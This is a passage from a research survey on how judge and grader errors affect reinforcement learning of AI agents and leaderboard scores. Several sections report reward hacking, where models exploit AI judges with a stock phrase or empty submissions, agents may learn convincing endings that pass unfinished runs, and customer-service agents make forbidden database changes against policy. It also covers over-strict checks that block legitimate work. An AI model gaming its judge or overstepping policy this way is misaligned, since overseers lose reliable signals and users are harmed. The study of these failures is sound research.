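Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of wrong rewards, mostly for mathematics and code, and found that many apparent contradictions come from comparing different kinds of error. Models often tolerate random errors well. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another study, which described noisy data as destructive, the errors came from wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes. These errors lowered scores by 1.5 to 9.8 points, depending on how many answers were wrong.

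Models don't always learn to exploit false successes. One group trained a model with software tests that accepted some incorrect programs. The flaws in the tests raised the training reward by about eight points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. AI judges seem easier to exploit. In one study, the model ended up giving the same stock phrase in 94% of its outputs. In another, training on mathematics collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to submit nothing. Retraining the judge on the outputs it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but a new search still found outputs that the retrained judge accepted 9–31% of the time.

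False failures can also lower the final result. On mathematics, correcting the naturally occurring false failures of a rule-based grader raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5. If a grader rejects every attempt in some area, the model gets no useful signal there and can't avoid the grader's error by changing its behaviour.

A judge's error rates can also change as the model it grades improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge whose false-success rate rose from 32% to 83% as it graded stronger models, which would cap its J at 0.17. Nobody measured this during training, but Li found the same tendency among judges of coding agents. A developer who measures a judge's error rates only before training may therefore overestimate how useful the judge's rewards will be later in training.

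The evidence covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Agents trained on judges' verdicts

Wan and colleagues list several earlier systems that trained agents on the verdicts of image-reading models, including DigiRL from 2024 and WebRL and ZeroGUI from 2025. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 claim that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist" is therefore too strong. But most such work provides little information about judge errors. Wan and colleagues point out that several recent systems compared their judge only with other judges or with the untrained agent. Two studies from the summer of 2026 provide more information about these errors.

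Wan and colleagues used GRPO to train two agents on three kinds of OSWorld tasks: web browsing, presentations and operating-system settings. The rewards came from either the benchmark's own checking programs or one of three judges. The table shows success on test tasks, measured by the checking programs and averaged over the three kinds of task. The judges' precision and recall come from the team's own difficult test set, where all three judges used small open models.

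| Source of rewards | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | Not tested | Not tested | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 72% | 62% | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 71% | 52% | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 69% | 81% | 28.0% | 31.6% |

SeekJudge-9B trained the best agents although it had the lowest precision of the three judges. Its agents even scored an average of 3.3 points higher than agents trained with the checking programs, with a standard error of 1.15. This is evidence against the simple rule that the most precise judge gives the best rewards. It doesn't show that recall matters more than precision, because SeekJudge-9B is also the best judge overall. Its J on AgentRewardBench was 0.69, compared with 0.47 for CUAJudge and 0.37 for OS-Themis, so the result also fits the theory that J determines the speed of learning.

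SeekJudge-9B also had the advantage of giving graded scores for the whole run and for each step, while the other judges only passed or failed the run. Wan and colleagues tested a pass-or-fail version with UI-TARS on the presentation tasks. The agent's test success rate was 35.9%, compared with 38.8% for the full version, 33.5% for CUAJudge and 30.4% for the checking programs. The pass-or-fail version's lead over CUAJudge is smaller than the expected variation between two training runs. There were also only 12 to 24 training and test tasks of each kind, so the ranking could change with other tasks.

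*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* tested whether adjusting the rewards to account for the judge's errors helps. A small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judged each run from only the instruction and the final screenshot. The researchers estimated both of its error rates on separate tasks and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to each verdict, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The table shows the agents' success rates, with a separate agent for each operating system.

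| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on raw verdicts | Trained on corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The raw verdicts improved the agents on all three benchmarks, so an imperfect judge can provide useful rewards. The reason for the additional gain from the correction is less clear. With the example judge's error rates, the correction would change the reward for every pass to 1.29 and for every fail to −0.14. This changes the size of the rewards but not which runs get the higher one, so it can't fix wrong verdicts. GRPO would cancel the correction completely, because it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. This study used an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which the size of the rewards can affect how fast and how stably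 the agent learns. That could explain the gain, but so could chance, since the published success rates have no error bars. The experiment doesn't show which of the two errors did more harm.

Sun and colleagues call false successes "the harmful error for a reward signal", but they evaluated only how well OS-Shepherd judges runs, not whether an agent trained with it would do better.

### Are false successes the worse error?

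The claim is best supported for errors that a model can learn to produce. Both kinds of learnable error change the model's behaviour, but a model that learns to trigger false successes can earn a reward without solving the task, while one that learns to avoid false failures still has to solve it. Judges of agents probably give false successes that a model can learn to trigger, because they often pass unfinished runs that look complete, and stopping early with a plausible record is easier than finishing a long task.

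Wrong rewards are a particular risk on tasks that the agent can't yet solve. With a perfect judge, a group of eight failures gives no training signal. The example judge would pass at least one of the eight in 57% of such groups, and training would then reinforce a failed run. If the judge passed runs at random, the effects would cancel out over time, but if it tends to pass those with the most convincing endings, the agent will learn to write such endings.

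The claim is weaker for random errors. The small difference at a J of 0.3 comes from one model with a low success rate, and the advantage formula predicts the opposite for a model that usually succeeds. The claim can also fail when the judge rejects every success on one type of task, or when successes are so rare that missing one leaves the whole group of attempts without a training signal. A developer who makes a judge stricter to avoid false successes may get a lower J and an agent that learns little from hard tasks. High precision alone is therefore not enough reason to choose a judge for reinforcement learning.

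To test the claim on agents, researchers could take tasks with a reliable check of the final state and deliberately corrupt the check's results. They would train the same agent with random false successes in one condition and random false failures in another, keeping J equal and drawing the errors separately for each run. Two more conditions would use realistic errors, one passing unfinished runs that end with a plausible report and the other failing successful runs that took an unusual route. Repeating the experiment with a weak and a strong starting agent would test the predicted reversal at a success rate of 50%. The researchers would also have to track both error rates during training and measure success on new tasks.

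The cost may explain why nobody has published such an experiment. In the study by Wan and colleagues, results from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of about two points. With that much variation, researchers would need about seven runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two conditions. For a difference of 1.4 points, as in the Python experiment, they would need about 32 per condition.

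## Observations from public leaderboards and deployed agents

Runs from leaderboards and deployed agents are useful because nobody altered them to challenge a judge, and people act on the verdicts. But people usually label only a small part of these runs, and the labelled sample is often unrepresentative. When two graders disagree about an unlabelled run, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

### Rescoring three web benchmarks

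Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to regrade two agents, Fara-7B and one built on GPT-5, on three benchmarks. The original judges used GPT-4o on WebVoyager and o4-mini on the other two benchmarks. The last column shows the verifier's score after the Rogan–Gladen correction, calculated with each of the two pairs of error rates measured on Fara-7B.

| Benchmark | Agent | Original judge | Universal Verifier | Verifier, corrected |
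|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 49–55% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | Above 100% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 13–22% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 67–71% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 25–33% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 52–58% |

Fara-7B's WebVoyager score fell from 74.6% to 37.9% under the verifier, but 37.9% is probably too low because the verifier fails about 31% of successful runs. After correction, the original score appears to be 20 to 26 points too high, rather than 37. The upper corrected estimate is 55%. Sampling error in the verifier's in-house recall alone gives that estimate a range of about 48% to 66%, which is still below 74.6%.

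The correction assumes that the verifier errs as often on Fara-7B's WebVoyager runs as on the labelled runs, none of which came from WebVoyager. This kind of assumption can fail. With a recall of 69%, the verifier would give a perfect agent a score of only 69%, but it gave the GPT-5 agent 71.0%. Its recall must therefore be higher for this agent, on WebVoyager tasks, or both. If WebVoyager successes are easier to recognise, the corrected figure for Fara-7B is too high.

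In Browserbase's *Training computer use models in the real world with Microsoft*, human reviewers examined the screenshots, the full run and the final state for each of 595 WebVoyager tasks and put Fara-7B's success rate at 62%. *Fara-7B* (2025), the paper introducing the agent, reports 73.5% from the GPT-4o judge. The two figures come from different runs, and Browserbase allowed up to five retries, which could have raised its score. Even so, the gap suggests that the judge overstated Fara-7B's success rate by roughly 12 points.

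On Online-Mind2Web, the size of the inflation depends on which human labels are right. The corrected figure of 13% relies on the Browserbase annotators' revised labels. With error rates measured against their original labels, the corrected figure is 33%, almost the same as the original judge's 32.2%.

Part of the gap on WebTailBench comes from different definitions of success. The benchmark gives full credit to an agent that correctly reports a sold-out booking, while the verifier's outcome verdict requires that the user's goal was achieved. The verifier's process score, which doesn't penalise agents for obstacles outside their control, would give success rates of 39.6% for Fara-7B and 63.5% for the GPT-5 agent, close to the original 39.6% and 62.5%. However, the process score and the original judge give the same result on only about three quarters of the runs, and their differences largely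 cancel out in the totals.

The labelled runs were also unrepresentative. The verifier passed about 40% of the in-house WebTailBench runs but only 23% of the full set, so its error rates on the full set may differ.

### Judged and human scores on Online-Mind2Web

*An Illusion of Progress?* provides better evidence because people labelled every run. At least two annotators graded each of six agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares their labels with those from WebJudge running on GPT-4o and on o4-mini. The error rates were calculated from the published success rates and agreement rates.

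| Agent | Success rate: human | Success rate: GPT-4o | Success rate: o4-mini | False successes: GPT-4o | False successes: o4-mini | False failures: o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% | 14% | 9% | 26% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% | 14% | 6% | 31% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% | 21% | 5% | 25% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 16% | 10% | 25% |
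| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% | 28% | 10% | 24% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% | 37% | 17% | 16% |

WebJudge overstated all six success rates by 3 to 11 points when it used GPT-4o, and understated all six by 1 to 9 points when it used o4-mini. The average gap for o4-mini is small, at 3.8 points, partly because its false successes and false failures offset each other.

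The GPT-4o judge marked 37% of Operator's failures and 28% of Claude 3.7's as successes, but 14–21% of the weaker agents' failures. This resembles the leniency towards strong agents that Li found in coding, though six agents are too few to establish a trend. The o4-mini version passed at most 17% of any agent's failures here, compared with 40% of Fara-7B's failures on the same benchmark in the Browserbase test. The agents and the annotators both differed, so we can't tell which caused the higher rate.

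These scores from human graders are far below the nearly 90% that developers had reported for Browser Use and Operator on WebVoyager. Judge errors explain only part of the difference, because Online-Mind2Web is also harder. A simple agent that searches Google and opens one result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

The gap between judged and human scores is larger for some newer agents. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reports that the company's own agent, Navigator, scored 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with WebJudge. Google's Gemini 2.5 agent scored 69.0% with human graders and 57.3% with WebJudge. Human graders scored Gemini almost eight points above Operator, while WebJudge scored it one point below. The post also gives both kinds of score for Claude 4.0 and 4.5, but they come from different runs, so the differences between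 them don't measure judge error.

The benchmark's maintainers publish human and automatic results separately, with human scores as the leaderboard's main measure. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* requires o4-mini for automatic grading and tells developers to remove the agent's final response and other written output. According to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, a submission now needs both a WebJudge result and a paid human review, which costs $3,500 for all 300 runs. Careerflow, which sells the reviews, says WebJudge is typically 6–10% off the true rate, though the gap for Navigator was 14 points.

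Human review matters even more near the top of the leaderboard. The two leading agents on Careerflow's page score 97.67% and 97.3%, a difference of one task. If WebJudge erred as often on such an agent as on Claude 3.7 or Operator, it would report a success rate of only about 74–82%. Human review can raise a score as well as lower it. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) first reported a score of 94.5% from an internal evaluation, and independent reviewers later revised the score to 97.3%.

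Unofficial rankings often mix scores from different graders. Browser Use's *Online Mind2Web Benchmark* lists official scores from human graders alongside companies' own results, including 93% for GPT-5.4, and notes that OpenAI did not publish the judge it used. If WebJudge missed successes as often as it did when grading Operator, even a perfect agent would score only 84%. OpenAI therefore probably used a more lenient judge, or WebJudge recognised successes more reliably than it did for Operator. In either case, the 93% is not directly comparable with the human-graded scores.

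### Four evaluators of the same customer-service runs

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared several ways of grading 2,160 runs from tau2-bench. The customers were simulated, but the agents could change a database, which makes some mistakes serious. In one run, an agent cancelled an airline reservation against company policy. The benchmark's scoring failed the run because the final database was wrong, but a judge using GPT-4.1-mini passed it because the conversation went smoothly.

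Overall, the benchmark's scoring passed 53% of runs and the judge passed 96%. When the judge graded a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98% of the time, so its disagreement with the benchmark was not random noise. But a judge that passes nearly every run will usually repeat its verdicts.

Two people then labelled 120 runs, chosen to cover different kinds of disagreement and weighted to represent the full set. The table shows error rates in judging whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly. Im reports errors as shares of all runs, so the rates below are those shares divided by the estimated share of failures (43%) or successes (57%). The last column counts database changes that the agent made when it should have made none.

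| Evaluator | False-success rate | False-failure rate | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 16% | 20% | 0 |
| Rule-based check for a database change | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92% | 3% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company policy | 0% | 74% | 0 |

The rule-based check compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. Its J is about 0.47, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's without the policy. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, which is unsurprising because the study counted only unexpected changes as forbidden and the check flags every unexpected change. It can't detect a change with the wrong content, such as a refund for the wrong item. A company would also have to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

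Giving GPT-4.1-mini the policy barely changed its verdicts, but GPT-5.6 Sol became so strict when given the policy that it failed 40 of the 55 runs that people had judged fully correct. GPT-6 Sol was similarly strict in Li's tau-bench study, so more information does not necessarily make a judge more accurate.

The human labels are uncertain too. The annotators, Im and a colleague, initially agreed on whether the request had been handled correctly in 84% of runs. The benchmark's scoring matched their final labels in an estimated 82% of runs, so some of its apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The annotators' kappa was only 0.31 on whether the agent had followed the policy, and no evaluator matched the final policy labels more often than a rule that called every run compliant.

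Im also tested model-based checks that reviewed database changes before the agent made them. Without these checks, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of runs. The checks did not significantly reduce that rate, and they sometimes blocked legitimate changes. The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the model repeatedly rejected a valid modification until the system ended the conversation. When a check runs before the change is made, a false failure prevents the agent from completing the task. The judge that graded the finished conversation passed this run even though the customer never got the change.

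### Missed defects in an ordering agent

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They used conversations generated by a program rather than ones with real customers. The conversations covered 34 kinds of scenario, in English and Mandarin, and most had five to nine customer turns. The program favoured scenarios that tend to produce complicated errors, so the results do not estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

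People reviewed the transcripts and recorded recurring patterns of defects. In one batch, the automatic system caught 2 of 9 patterns, or 22% (confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it marked none as failed, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The "one in five" in the title is a rough estimate of recall with defects as the positive class, since the system caught about 18% of patterns across batches. The four fifths it missed resemble false successes, but they are kinds of defect, whereas a false success is a failed conversation that a judge passed.

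The system tended to catch problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language. It missed problems that required comparing several turns, such as items in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered, or an order that the agent placed without clear confirmation. In one test conversation, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then asked to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to connect the allergy with the earlier items to recognise the danger.

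Much of the failure came from the software around the judge. The judge scored conversations for intent, brand voice and personalisation, but the gate that decided whether a conversation passed ignored those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate failed none of them. Of the 114 notes about confirmation or the cart, 113 came with a low score for brand voice, because the judge had no category for such problems. The study credits the gate with catching the two patterns in the first batch, which is hard to reconcile with this design. They may have come from a separate log of low scores.

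Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. The judge's warnings would then have an effect, but many of them may be false alarms. Two annotators independently reviewed 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output and found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%), respectively. The judge had suspected a bug in 57% of the 220 conversations. The samples may differ and the annotators probably missed some defects, but the gap is large enough that a connected gate could reject many good conversations. Measuring both false successes and false failures would require human labels for a random sample of real conversations.
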